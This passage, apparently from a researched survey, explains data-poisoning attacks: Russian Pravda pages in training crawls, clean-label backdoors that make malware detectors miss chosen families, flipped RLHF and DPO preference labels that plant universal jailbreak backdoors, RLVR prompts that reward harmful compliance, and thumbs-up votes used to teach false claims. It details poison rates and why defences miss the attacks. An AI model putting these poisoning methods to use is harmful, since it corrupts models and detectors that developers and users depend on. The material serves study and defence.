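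The group had about 46,000 followers by then. Reddit told AdNews that it had taken no action because the group is clearly satire. The group's posts could still enter later training corpora, and other campaigns, such as Poison Fountain, target training data directly. But a model trained on this hoax would also be trained on much accurate news about the president, so the hoax would probably have little effect unless it spread far more widely or filters removed much of that news.

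### Evidence from training data

Controlled experiments have shown that false text in training data can change a model's answers, but nobody has yet shown that the Pravda network has changed a commercial chatbot's answers this way. The closest evidence comes from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, whose *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia articles that cited the network. These citations give the network's claims another way to reach search results and training data.

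A year later, DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found about 40,000 English-language Pravda pages in Common Crawl for November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. That is about 0.002% of a monthly crawl, which holds roughly 2 billion pages. If the Pravda pages passed rule-based and quality filters at the rates measured in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, about 5,400 would remain. That is more than the 2,000 articles in the vaccine experiment, but the Pravda pages cover many subjects and would be part of a much larger corpus.

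DFRLab tested whether a model had learned such material by giving Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model without post-training, the first sentence of an article and letting it continue. The model reproduced almost word for word a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT that repeated a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. DFRLab could not run the same test on most Pravda articles because they were published after the model's training data ended in December 2023.

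Reciting an article shows that a model was trained on the text, but not that a chatbot built from that model would present the story as true, since the model might recite an article debunking it just as readily. A model may also have been trained on articles it doesn't recite. Llama did not reproduce articles from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from its news site. Meta may have filtered them out, or the model may have been trained on them too few times to memorise them.

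Some developers now remove such sites before training. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports excluding the Pravda network and websites sanctioned under EU law, and says its developers knew of no earlier model for which this had been done. Blocking listed sites works less well against a network that copies other people's articles, because the same text may remain on unlisted pages. A developer could measure the network's effect by training two otherwise identical models, one with its pages and one without, and questioning both with search turned off.

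## Malware detectors trained to miss chosen files

Like developers of language models, companies that build malware detectors train them on material from strangers. Malware changes constantly, and harmless software is so varied that a good detector may need tens or hundreds of millions of example files. Companies therefore add files submitted by the public, including some from people who write malware. These people can submit files that train a detector to miss malware of their choice while it stays as accurate as before on everything else.

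### Who supplies the files and who labels them

Anyone can upload a file to VirusTotal, a service that runs more than 70 antivirus programs on it and reports how many consider it malicious. Security companies obtain streams of these files and reports, known as threat feeds, and turn the verdicts into labels. The number of programs that must flag a file before it is labelled as malware varies. In EMBER, a public dataset of Windows programs, each file labelled as malware was flagged by at least 40, while researchers working with Android apps have treated four as enough. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day, so people can't check many of these labels by hand.

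Attackers can't label their own malware as harmless, but they can upload harmless programs, which antivirus programs will correctly label as harmless. In a clean-label attack, the attacker poisons the training data by adding something to a file, and every poisoned example has its correct label. Checking the labels therefore doesn't reveal the attack, and the same was true of the early spam-filter attacks.

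### How harmless files teach a false sign of safety

*Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) studies detectors that judge a program by measured features, such as its size, without running it. The attacker gives many harmless programs the same unusual combination of feature values and submits them. A detector trained on these files learns to associate the combination with harmless programs. The attacker then gives malware the same combination, which acts as a backdoor trigger, so that the detector classifies the malware as harmless.

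To choose the features, Severi and colleagues used SHAP, a tool that researchers developed to explain a model's predictions. SHAP assigns each feature a contribution, which is positive if the feature pushes the prediction towards malware and negative if it pushes it towards harmless. If p is the probability of malware according to the detector, then

ln(p / (1 − p)) = base value + sum of the features' contributions

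Suppose the base value is zero and the contributions for a piece of malware add up to 3. The detector then gives a 95% probability of malware. If poisoned training has given the trigger a contribution of −6, the sum for a copy with the trigger is −3 and the probability drops to 5%, even though the contributions from the rest of the file still add up to 3.

The attacker adds up each feature's contribution to the detector's output across many files to find the most influential features, then chooses values for them. Choosing each value separately for its effect soon produces a combination that no genuine file contains, so nothing in the clean data contradicts what the detector learns about it. The attacker can instead build the trigger from values that already occur together in harmless programs. This makes the poisoned files harder to spot but usually weakens the attack.

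The researchers trained a detector made of decision trees on 600,000 EMBER files, half of them harmless. Their trigger set 8 of the 2,351 features. When 6,000 of the training files (1%) were harmless programs carrying the trigger, the poisoned detector caught less than 3% of the malware that an unpoisoned detector had caught, once that malware carried the trigger too. Accuracy on ordinary test files was 98.6%, the same as without poison. With 1,500 poisoned files (0.25%), the detector still caught 31% of this malware. A neural network was harder to poison and required triggers with more features.

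These results assume that the attacker can set any feature to any value found in harmless files. In a real Windows program, many features depend on one another or are impractical to control, and the researchers' editing tool could change only 17. With this restriction and 1% poison, the tree-based detector still caught 56% of marked malware in the strongest attack they used to test defences, and 83% when the trigger was built to blend in. Marking a file could also break it. After the tool processed 100 pieces of malware, only 47 still behaved maliciously in a test environment. The tool marked 75 of 100 harmless programs, and all 75 kept their harmless label.

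Severi and colleagues then tried to filter out the poison. An isolation forest, which looks for unusual examples, found all 6,000 poisoned files in the strongest attack but also discarded about 11,500 genuine ones. Retraining without these files restored detection of marked malware to 99%. The same filter found only 204 of the 6,000 poisoned files when the trigger blended in. Its success against the strongest attack depended on examining just the 32 most influential features. When it examined every feature, it found about 1% of the poisoned files.

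### A backdoor for one malware family

The backdoor in that study protects any malware that carries the trigger, including programs by the attacker's competitors. *Jigsaw Puzzle* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) points out that malware authors have little reason to protect anyone's work but their own, and that a narrower attack might leave fewer traces. Programs by the same author often share code and habits, so the researchers designed a trigger that works only when combined with the traits of one malware family. The detector should still flag other malware that carries the trigger.

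The test used 149,534 Android apps from 2015 and 2016, including 14,775 pieces of malware from 400 families. The poison was roughly 100 harmless, correctly labeled apps, or 0.1% of the training set. An earlier selective attack, described in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025), needed a 15% contamination rate to hide more than 80% of its chosen malware.

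Yang and colleagues tried the attack on ten malware families, and between 74% and 98% of the marked malware passed as harmless. With the same triggers, between 9% and 66% of other families' malware also passed. The attack was least selective for families that closely resembled other malware, because they had few distinctive traits for the trigger to depend on. The poisoned detector's F1 score on ordinary files stayed between 92.3% and 92.8%, compared with 92.6% for an unpoisoned detector.

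In these tests, the attacker had the full training set and a copy of the detector's design. Less knowledge sometimes weakened the attack. For one family, success fell from 95% to 49% when the attacker had only 10% of the data, but was 91% with 20%. Correctly labelled malware from the target family helped the defender little, and at least 88% of the marked files still passed even when the training set included about two thirds of the family's samples.

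### Why selectivity defeated the detectors

Yang and colleagues tested four methods of detecting backdoors. MNTD was the most effective against ordinary backdoors. To use it, a defender trains thousands of small models, half of them with random backdoors, and then trains another classifier to distinguish the two groups by their outputs on a set of test inputs. The researchers measured its performance by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. MNTD reached 0.919 against the best-hidden version of the attack by Severi and colleagues. The table shows MNTD's results on the Android data, where the universal backdoor hides any malware that contains the trigger.

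| Backdoor | Marked target malware missed | Other marked malware missed | AUC of MNTD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universal | 99.98% | Not applicable | 0.960 |
| Mobisec family only | 97.9% | 23.4% | 0.518 |
| Leadbolt family only | 92.7% | 8.7% | 0.545 |
| Tencentprotect family only | 95.4% | 50.0% | 0.533 |

Many detection methods assume that a trigger changes the model's answer whatever else is in the input. STRIP, another of the four, mixes a suspicious file's features with those of many other files. If the file contains a universal trigger, the mixtures tend to get the same answer, which reveals the trigger. A selective trigger works only in files that also have the family's traits, and mixing disrupts that combination. STRIP's AUC was 0.80 against the universal backdoor but below 0.5 against the selective ones. Neural Cleanse searches for one small change that makes every file look harmless,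 which a selective backdoor need not create.

Selectivity probably explains only part of the difference. In the test on the universal backdoor, MNTD's training examples used triggers drawn from the features most typical of harmless apps, and the real trigger came from the same features. For the selective backdoors, it had to allow for triggers made from any of 10,000 features. Some of the other methods were designed for images or for models with many possible answers, and worked poorly on a detector that has only two. The fourth method, which looks for separate clusters within each class of training data, also raised false alarms on clean models.

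A defender could search for a backdoor in one malware family at a time. Yang and colleagues expect attackers to respond by splitting a family into smaller groups with different triggers, or by protecting only new variants that no defender has collected.

### What an overall score hides

Ordinary accuracy tests can also fail to reveal the poisoning. Suppose a detector catches 9,900 of 10,000 malware samples, or 99%. After poisoning, it misses all 20 samples from one family, which it used to catch, and nothing else changes. It now catches 9,880, or 98.8%. If the company tests each version on a fresh sample of 10,000, chance alone typically changes the result by about 0.15 percentage points, so the company could easily dismiss a fall of 0.2 points.

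Reporting results by family would show that the detector caught none of the 20. But if the test set contains no files from that family, the score stays at 99% and the report has no entry for the family. The test set is bound to lack these files if the malware's author has not yet released any.

A test set can reveal a backdoor only if it includes files from the target family that carry the trigger. The selective backdoors were meant to leave malware from that family detectable when it lacked the trigger, so the family's detection results on old samples could look normal.

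Small families make such reports harder to interpret. In the Android dataset, 13 families accounted for 80% of the malware, and the other 387 averaged fewer than eight files each. Setting aside a third of the data for testing leaves about two or three test files for each of these small families. If a family has two test files, a detector that misses 10% of malware at random will miss both 1% of the time. Across 387 families of that size, about four would look like blind spots by chance.

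### Newer data and better carriers

Both attacks predate current detectors and datasets. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*, Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated the approach of Severi and colleagues on EMBER data from 2018 and 2024, with 1% of the data poisoned. Only 3% to 17% of marked malware escaped detection on the newer data when they poisoned randomly chosen harmless files, compared with 6% to 78% on the older data, depending on how they chose the trigger's values. When they instead poisoned harmless files that resembled malware, 67% to 99% escaped on the newer data.

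A likely reason is that a detector already recognises most harmless files, so learning the trigger adds little to its accuracy. A harmless file that looks malicious is harder to classify, so the trigger helps the detector label it correctly. *RAMP* (Xin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) exploits this by altering harmless programs until a detector rates them as more suspicious, while antivirus programs still label them as harmless. The paper reports the largest gains at low poison rates. The attacker doesn't need to know how the detector works, but must be able to submit files to it and see its scores.

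Utomo and colleagues also found that strong triggers tend to be easy to filter out. On the 2024 data, an isolation forest filter found all the poison from the two methods that hid 99% of marked malware. But another way of choosing the values hid 98.9% of the malware, and the filter found only 10% of its poison. All these figures come from editing lists of feature values. The researchers did not build working programs with the triggers, and doing so had greatly weakened the original attack.

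### When the labels are wrong too

Later researchers have shown that an attacker can control the labels, which Severi and colleagues had assumed was impossible. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) added small malicious patterns to legitimate Android apps so that antivirus programs labelled them as malware. They report that various detectors became unusable when such samples made up just 1% of the training data.

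In *Weaponizing Ground Truth*, a separate team, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), changed labels in both directions. Antivirus programs often look for short, characteristic patterns, while a machine-learning detector usually draws on the whole file. A tiny edit can therefore reverse the antivirus verdict even though the file looks almost the same to the detector, which then learns the wrong label for that kind of file.

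The researchers chose 30 pieces of malware and 30 harmless programs as targets and added 100 mislabelled near-copies of each to the training data, or 0.06% of the data per target. They trained eight types of detector using labels from 13 antivirus programs. On average, the detectors misclassified 92% of the original targets. With five copies per target, they misclassified 56%. Across the experiments, the average F1 score on other files fell by no more than 0.15 points. The targets contained no trigger, so anyone who tested those files would have seen the errors.

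Six defences helped little, and the attack still succeeded on at least 82% of targets. One reason is that most of these defences are designed to detect examples that stand out, and the near-copies resemble ordinary files.

The attack was less successful on VirusTotal itself. Edited harmless programs went from no detections to an average of 26, enough for many dataset builders to label them malware. Edited malware fell from 52 detections to 29, still normally enough for a malware label. The evidence is therefore stronger that an attacker could make harmless software look dangerous in practice than that one could hide malware. The experiments also assume that a company collects the attacker's files and keeps them. Many companies may remove near-duplicates, rescan files later or give more weight to trusted sources, and the experiments did not test the attack against such checks.

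### Filtering the feed and repairing the detector

Yang, Wang and colleagues also recommend those checks. Dataset builders could record where each file came from, limit the number of near-copies, and examine a file's behaviour when antivirus programs label it differently or suddenly change their labels. Limiting near-copies should help most against the researchers' attack, which depends on repetition.

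Filtering training data too strictly discards useful clean files, as Dolejš and colleagues found in a small preliminary experiment. They altered malware to look harmless and added it to a detector's training data. The altered malware did no harm when labelled correctly, but with the wrong labels, the most damaging version reduced the share of malware caught from 94.7% to 86.0%. Much of that loss seems to have come from a stricter threshold for calling a file malicious, because false alarms also fell, from 3.2% to 0.9%, and the detector's AUC barely changed. A filter that accepted a file only if three models agreed on it stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware, but it also rejected 15.5% of the clean data, which a company needs to keep up with new software.

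Another option is to repair the detector after training. In *PBP*, Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2024) use a small set of clean files to find the neurons that a backdoor seems to depend on, then train the network further to weaken them. They report cutting attack success from 100% to almost zero with clean data equal to 1% of the training set, and the method also worked against Jigsaw Puzzle. It is designed for neural networks, so it does not apply to detectors made of decision trees, like the one Severi and colleagues attacked most successfully.

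The defender must also be sure that the 1% is clean, which is difficult when poisoned files have correct labels. *Model-agnostic clean-label backdoor mitigation in cybersecurity environments* (2024), which Severi co-wrote, describes a defence that needs no separate clean dataset and works with any type of model. The defence reduced attack success in several scenarios with few additional false alarms. Like the other defences from 2024, however, it predates the attacks that use disguised carriers or manipulated antivirus labels.

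## Poisoned preference labels and automatic rewards

Many of the labels used to train chatbots come from people who compare two answers and record which is better. Developers often hire outside annotators for this work, and some products also collect votes from ordinary users. A dishonest annotator can mark the worse answer as the better one. Enough false labels can change how the finished model behaves, even though the annotator never writes any of its answers.

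### From a false label to a changed model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), annotators' comparisons train a reward model, whose scores are used to train the language model. A false label can therefore affect the language model's answers only by changing those scores.

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a loss based on the Bradley-Terry formula:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−d)))

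Here d is the score of the answer labelled as better minus the score of the other answer. The slope of the loss determines how hard each comparison pulls on the scores:

weight = 1 / (1 + exp(d))

Suppose the reward model scores a harmless answer 2 points above a harmful one. With a correct label, d is 2 and the weight is only 0.12, because the model already ranks the answers that way. Flipping the label changes d to −2 and raises the weight to 0.88, so the comparison pushes the scores in the harmful answer's favor about seven times as strongly.

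A few flipped labels still can't reverse the model's ranking if honest labels surround them, because their influence shrinks as the gap closes. Under the formula, a gap of 2 means that honest annotators choose the harmless answer 88% of the time. If an attacker flips 5% of these labels at random, the harmless answer still wins 84% of comparisons, and the estimated gap falls only to about 1.7. An attacker flipping labels at random would have to flip more than half of them to reverse the order.

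A trigger that appears only in the attacker's comparisons removes this protection, much as a rare trigger does in pretraining. The reward model can then learn to score harmful answers higher when the trigger is present, while scoring everything else as before.

### An annotator's backdoor

Rando and Tramèr (2023) were the first to study this attack in detail, in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*. Their attacker is an annotator who writes harmful requests, adds a trigger to each and marks the more harmful of two answers as the better one. The attacker wants a model that refuses harmful requests as usual but answers any of them when the trigger is present.

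They simulated the annotator by altering a public Anthropic dataset of about 42,500 comparisons, in which people had chosen the more harmless answer. The table shows how often a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on this data scored the harmless answer higher.

| Poison rate | Poisoned comparisons | Accuracy without the trigger | Accuracy with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% |
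| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% |
| 1% | 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% |
| 3% | 1,276 | 74.1% | 38.2% |
| 5% | 2,127 | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% |

With only 0.5% of the comparisons poisoned, the reward model scored the harmful answer higher in most triggered pairs. At 10%, its accuracy on these pairs was 27%, so it scored the harmful answer higher in 73% of them, almost exactly as often as it normally scored the harmless answer higher. Accuracy without the trigger never fell, so a developer who tested the reward model on ordinary comparisons would not have noticed the attack.

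The backdoor was much harder to pass on to the language model. Rando and Tramèr trained models with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning method. At both sizes, the backdoor appeared only when about 5% of the comparisons were poisoned, ten times the rate that corrupted the reward model. The models remained safe on prompts without the trigger.

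The difference arises mainly because the attacker loses control of the answers. While the reward model is learning, the attacker decides which of two answers counts as better. During reinforcement learning, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so training can reinforce a harmful answer only if the language model writes one. More poison helps the attacker by making the reward model more confident in its reversed judgement and by putting more triggered prompts into reinforcement learning, which reuses the annotators' prompts. Rando and Tramèr also suggest that RLHF tolerates some poison because it has to tolerate frequent disagreement among honest annotators.

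A 3% poison rate was enough when the attacker targeted a single subject, murder, but the backdoor worked poorly on other subjects. A 3% rate was also enough when reinforcement learning made two passes over the data. That backdoor was weaker than the one from a single pass at 5%, even though the model had trained on triggered prompts more often. Unlike in the gibberish experiment, the share of poisoned data seemed to matter more here than the number of poisoned examples.

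Reinforcement learning also extended the backdoor to unfamiliar prompts and subjects, which did not happen when the researchers used only supervised fine-tuning on the poisoned data. Searching the dataset for harmful requests would not reveal the attack, because developers collect such requests to teach models to refuse them.

### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which has no separate reward model, uses the same loss but calculates d from the language model's own probabilities:

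d = β × [ln(π(A) / π₀(A)) − ln(π(B) / π₀(B))]

A is the answer labelled as better and B is the other one. π is the probability that the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability before this training, and β controls how far the model may move from its starting point. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has raised the log-probability of a harmless answer by 10 and lowered that of a harmful one by 10. The gap is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, and a flipped label again pulls about seven times as hard as a correct one, but here it acts directly on the model that will answer users.

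Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, attacked DPO using the same Anthropic comparisons and three models with about 7 billion parameters. When they chose comparisons at random, added a trigger and flipped the labels, they needed to poison 4% to 5% of the data, much as with PPO. About 0.5%, or 212 comparisons, could be enough when they first trained a model on clean data and then poisoned the comparisons about which it was most confident.

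The loss may explain why this works, because a flipped label at a gap of 4 affects training with a weight of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1. After five passes through data with 0.5% carefully chosen poison, GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to triggered prompts at 3.42 out of 5. With random poison, the rating was 2.26 at 0.5% and reached 3.43 at 4%. However, 0.5% poison had almost no effect after two passes, and on Mistral the attack was much stronger at 1% than at 0.5%.

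A similar selection had made little difference in Rando and Tramèr's experiments with PPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that training in two stages makes careful selection harder to exploit. Their attack also requires access to the whole dataset and a clean model similar to the victim's. Among the top 0.5% of comparisons, the selections for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, while those for Llama 2 shared almost nothing with either. An attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train may therefore have to poison more of the data.

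Without a trigger, the attacker needed to flip as many as 25% of the labels, even when choosing them carefully. This fits the earlier calculation, because honest labels on similar prompts now counteract the false ones.

The researchers also tried filtering out data with unusual internal representations, unusual gradients or high losses, but this caught little of the poison. Removing the 10% of comparisons with the lowest loss caught about 60% of the carefully chosen poison but worked poorly against random poison.

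### Attacks that leave safety scores alone

An attacker may want longer answers rather than harmful ones, because longer answers cost users more when a provider charges by the token. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) tried this with a method called RankPoison, which flipped 5% of the labels in a safety dataset. It chose pairs in which the rejected answer was much longer but about as safe as the preferred one, so that the false labels would teach the reward model to favor length without much changing how it judged safety.

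For 73% of prompts, the resulting model gave a longer answer than an unpoisoned model did, compared with 57% when the researchers flipped labels at random. The reward model's accuracy on safety fell only from 69.9% to 69.0%. However, the average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86, which a developer who measured length would easily notice.

Wang and colleagues also planted a backdoor without editing any prompts. They flipped labels only on questions that started with a common question word, and the model then gave longer answers to 70% of those questions and 54% of other prompts. An attacker who can only rank answers can therefore use a trigger if it already occurs in the data.

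Models differ greatly in how easily they learn poisoned preferences. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) trained 22 models with DPO on data in which 3% of the comparisons contained a trigger and a preferred answer edited to mention a chosen brand or political subject. On average, the trigger raised the frequency of these mentions by less than 1 percentage point in the least affected model and by 82 points in the most affected. Without the trigger, the frequency stayed within 3 points of normal in all but one model.

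Larger models were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen 2.5 models, the increase was 8 points with 0.5 billion parameters, 78 with 14 billion and 54 with 32 billion. For Llama 2, it fell from 67 points with 7 billion parameters to 12 with 13 billion. Fu and colleagues think differences in pretraining data, design and training probably explain much of the variation.

A developer might even choose poisoned preference data because it improves a benchmark score. In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the comparisons taught two models to express a negative view of AI when the subject came up, even if the user hadn't asked for an opinion. Both models still scored higher on the benchmark than before the training.

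### Second opinions and audits

A second annotator can catch false labels, but honest annotators also disagree with each other. An attacker might mislabel 500 of 10,000 comparisons with a score gap of 2. If an independent, honest annotator then labelled every pair again, the new labels would conflict with about 440 of the false labels and about 2,000 of the 9,500 honest ones.

Discarding every conflict would remove 88% of the poison and 21% of the good data, and cut the poison rate from 5% to about 0.8%. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, that rate was too low to affect the final model but high enough to corrupt the reward model. The check also works less well when the two answers are similar in quality, because honest annotators then disagree almost half the time. RankPoison targets pairs that are close in safety, so annotators judging safety would often disagree about them even without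 the attack.

Rando and Tramèr suggest having one person write each prompt and another rank the answers, although they did not test this. In their dataset, a single annotator had done both. An annotator who only ranks answers can't add a trigger to the prompt. This should make the attack much harder, since Pathmanathan and colleagues needed a 25% poison rate when they used no trigger. But separating the jobs would not stop the backdoor based on a question word, because the prompts already contained that word.

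Developers can also examine the reward model's internal activity. *SAFER* (Shi, Xie and colleagues, 2026) used a sparse autoencoder, a network that separates this activity into many individual features, and identified 32 related to safety. A comparison scored high if the preferred answer activated safe features much more strongly, and unsafe features much less strongly, than the rejected answer did. A low score suggests that the label may be wrong.

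When the researchers removed the lowest-scoring 4% of comparisons and retrained a 1-billion-parameter reward model, its score on a safety benchmark rose from 92.3% to 94.2%. A 3-billion-parameter model's score rose from 94.9% to 96.5%. Removing more data did not raise the scores further. The researchers had not poisoned this data, so the improvement comes from removing ordinary mistakes and unhelpful comparisons, and doesn't measure how well the method would undo an attack.

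An attacker can use the same scores to choose which labels to flip. When Shi and colleagues flipped the highest-scoring 0.5%, the smaller model's safety score fell to 83.1%, while its score on general chat barely changed. Flipping 5% at random left the safety score at 92.8%. A separate safety test would reveal the nine-point drop, but not a backdoor that affects only prompts containing its trigger.

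### How many labels must an attacker flip?

*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, May 2026) studies an attacker who can flip labels in a fixed dataset but can't add comparisons. The paper analyses a simplified form of DPO in which the model's choices depend on a weighted sum of fixed numerical features of each answer.

They proved that flipping a label shifts the training gradient, which determines the next adjustment to the model, by an amount that doesn't depend on what the model has learned so far. In the earlier example, where the gap is 2, the correct label pulls one way with a weight of 0.12 and the flipped label pulls the other way with a weight of 0.88, so the total change is 1. At a gap of zero, both weights are 0.5 and the change is again 1. In the simplified model, each flip therefore shifts the gradient by β times the difference between the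 two answers' features.

The attacker has to find a set of flips whose shifts add up to the desired change. Finding the smallest set is computationally hard in general, but Yang and colleagues proved a lower limit on its size:

number of flips ≥ G / (2β)

G is the size of the gradient that the clean data would produce if the model were already the one the attacker wants, so it measures how strongly the honest labels would pull the model away from that goal. Because G sums over all the comparisons, it grows roughly in proportion to the dataset if new comparisons resemble the old ones. An attacker who wants to change the model's general behaviour must then flip a roughly fixed share of the labels, whereas the gibberish backdoor required a nearly constant number of documents.

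Yang and colleagues also proved that an attack with a given number of flips is impossible when the individual shifts are too small and point in sufficiently different directions. A developer could use this condition to certify a dataset against a particular target, at least in the simplified model, but a dataset that fails the test is not necessarily vulnerable.

Their experiments were small. In one test on 50 comparisons from the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, the researchers chose seven labels to flip and calculated the resulting model. Two search methods, given that model as the target but not told which labels had been flipped, found the same seven. This shows that the methods can find a solution known to exist, but not that an attacker could reach any goal. Seven flips were also 14% of the labels, and the attacker knew all the data and features. In an ordinary neural network, the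 effect of a flip generally changes as the model learns, which makes the search harder.

### How a correct checker can reward harmful answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks each answer, for example by comparing it with the known solution to a mathematics problem or by running code against tests. An attacker therefore has no human preference labels to flip and no reward model to corrupt. But in *Backdoors in RLVR* (April 2026), Guo, Shi and colleagues planted backdoors by adding 200 poisoned prompts, about 2% of the training data, without altering the checking program.

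The researchers designed each poisoned prompt to combine an ordinary problem with a harmful request, so that a model that refused the request would also leave the problem unsolved. The reward program checked only the solution. It rewarded a correct solution even if the response also contained harmful instructions, and gave no reward when a refusal left the problem unsolved. Every reward was accurate, yet training taught the model to comply with harmful requests when the trigger was present.

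The training method reinforces this behaviour by comparing several responses to the same prompt:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose a model writes eight responses to a prompt. Two comply and solve the problem, earning a reward of 1 each, and six refuse and earn 0. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each compliant response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each refusal about −0.6. Training therefore makes compliance more likely. If all eight refuse, their rewards are equal and the prompt has no effect. The attack therefore relies on harmful behaviour that safety training has made rare but not removed.

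Guo and colleagues tested five models with 3 billion to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and coding. When the trigger was present, the poisoned models gave harmful answers to between 61% and 76% of harmful requests, compared with 11% to 26% for models trained only on clean data. The poisoned models scored within 1.4 percentage points of the clean-trained models on ordinary tasks, and their safety without the trigger barely changed. Changing the amount of clean data had little effect on the attack's success when the number of poisoned prompts stayed the same.

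Of the training methods they compared, supervised fine-tuning needed only about 50 poisoned examples, while RLHF produced the weakest backdoors. This is consistent with Rando and Tramèr's difficulty in getting theirs past the reward model. The RLVR backdoors were harder to remove than the fine-tuned ones. With 200 poisoned examples and a 3-billion-parameter model, the RLVR attack still succeeded 57% and 61% of the time against two backdoor defences, compared with 29% and 24% for fine-tuning.

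The backdoor may not give an attacker much new capability. On one benchmark of harmful requests, it succeeded 59% of the time on a 7-billion-parameter model, while an existing method of persuading models to comply succeeded 76% of the time on the same model without poisoning. Combining the two raised the rate to 90%.

The trigger is also a set of lengthy instructions, which Guo and colleagues acknowledge are easier to detect than a single word. Developers who use prompt collections from strangers could search them for such instructions before training. They could also have a separate model check each whole response for safety and withhold the reward if it is harmful. If that check was accurate, this would remove the incentive to comply.

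## One user's votes: changing a model through thumbs-up feedback

An ordinary chatbot user can't label training data or add prompts to it. They can only type prompts and press thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers. But some companies later train their models on those votes, so a vote may change the model itself, unlike a forged vote on a public leaderboard, which changes a ranking. *LLM Hypnosis*, released by Hilel, Bhagwat and colleagues in July 2025 and since revised, tested whether one user could use these votes to teach a model a false claim that it would then repeat to other people.

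### Why the attacker wants a coin toss

The attacker writes a prompt that gives the model a true answer and a false one and asks it to choose at random. The attacker upvotes the false answer when it appears and can downvote the true one. If the company trains on these votes, the model becomes more likely to give the false answer. The attacker hopes this will also happen when other people ask the question normally.

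The method works best when the model gives the false answer about half the time. If it never does, the attacker has nothing to vote for, and if it always does, a vote can't make the answer much more likely. Suppose a model has only two possible answers and gives the false one with probability p. The pull of a thumbs-up on the false answer is then proportional to 1 − p, so

average pull per prompt = p × (1 − p), up to a constant

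This is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.01 when p is 1% or 99%. Voting against the true answer doubles the pull but doesn't change the best value of p.

With such prompts, real models came fairly close to choosing each answer half the time. GPT-5 gave the false answer 43% of the time, Qwen 2.5-7B 47% and Zephyr-7B 68%. At GPT-5's rate, an attacker would need about 465 prompts to cast 200 votes for the false answer.

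### How a single vote trains a model

DPO learns from pairs of answers, but a thumbs-up rates only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a loss, named after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, that works with single votes. It uses r, the logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become since training began, and z, a measure of how far the model's answers have shifted overall.

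loss after a thumbs-up = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (r − z)))

loss after a thumbs-down = 1 − 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (z − r)))

Training makes a liked answer more likely and a disliked answer less likely. For a liked answer, the loss falls only if the answer's likelihood rises by more than the model has shifted in general. The constant β controls how quickly the loss levels off.

A vote has the most influence when r equals z, where the slope of the curve gives it a weight of 0.25, and the weight shrinks as r moves away from z in either direction. If other training has pushed so hard against a liked answer that β × (r − z) is −4, the weight is only 0.018, whereas DPO would give a flipped label at that gap a weight of 0.98. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as a possible advantage, because a vote that conflicts so strongly with everything else the model has learned may be a mistake. But the model may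 also ignore correct votes that are hard to learn from.

This feature probably gives little protection against the attack. At the start of training, r and z are zero for every answer, so the false votes begin with their full weight. For the feature to help, other users' votes would first have to push the model away from the false claim, and few of those votes are likely to concern an obscure subject the attacker has chosen.

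### Choosing a false answer and writing one

Hilel and colleagues experimented with Zephyr-7B and Qwen 2.5-7B, open models with about 7 billion parameters. Their standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 (10%) were poisoned. The other 1,800 stood in for ordinary users' feedback. They assembled the poisoned votes with a script, so the experiment did not involve a live chatbot.

To find an upper limit, the researchers first gave the attacker direct access to the training data, so the attacker could pair a normal question with the false answer and mark that answer as liked. An ordinary user can't do this, because the company stores each vote with the prompt that produced the answer. The table shows how often the models gave the attacker's answer after training.

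| What the attacker planted | Multiple choice | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| False fact, with direct access to the data | 97% | 93% |
| Claim about an invented animal, by voting | 65% | No clear effect |
| False financial news, by voting | 80.7% | No clear effect |
| Insecure code, by voting | 53% | 60% |

Before training, the model chose the false claim about the animal 5% of the time. The basic two-answer prompt raised this to 51%, and adding the target question to the prompt raised it to 65%. Each test had two options, so the basic attack removed the model's tendency to reject the claim but left it choosing the claim about as often as random guessing would.

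The financial result looks stronger than the animal result, but the model already chose the false news 34% of the time before training. The gain was 47 percentage points, compared with 60 for the animal. (The researchers' conference poster gives 86.7% for the financial news instead of 80.7%.)

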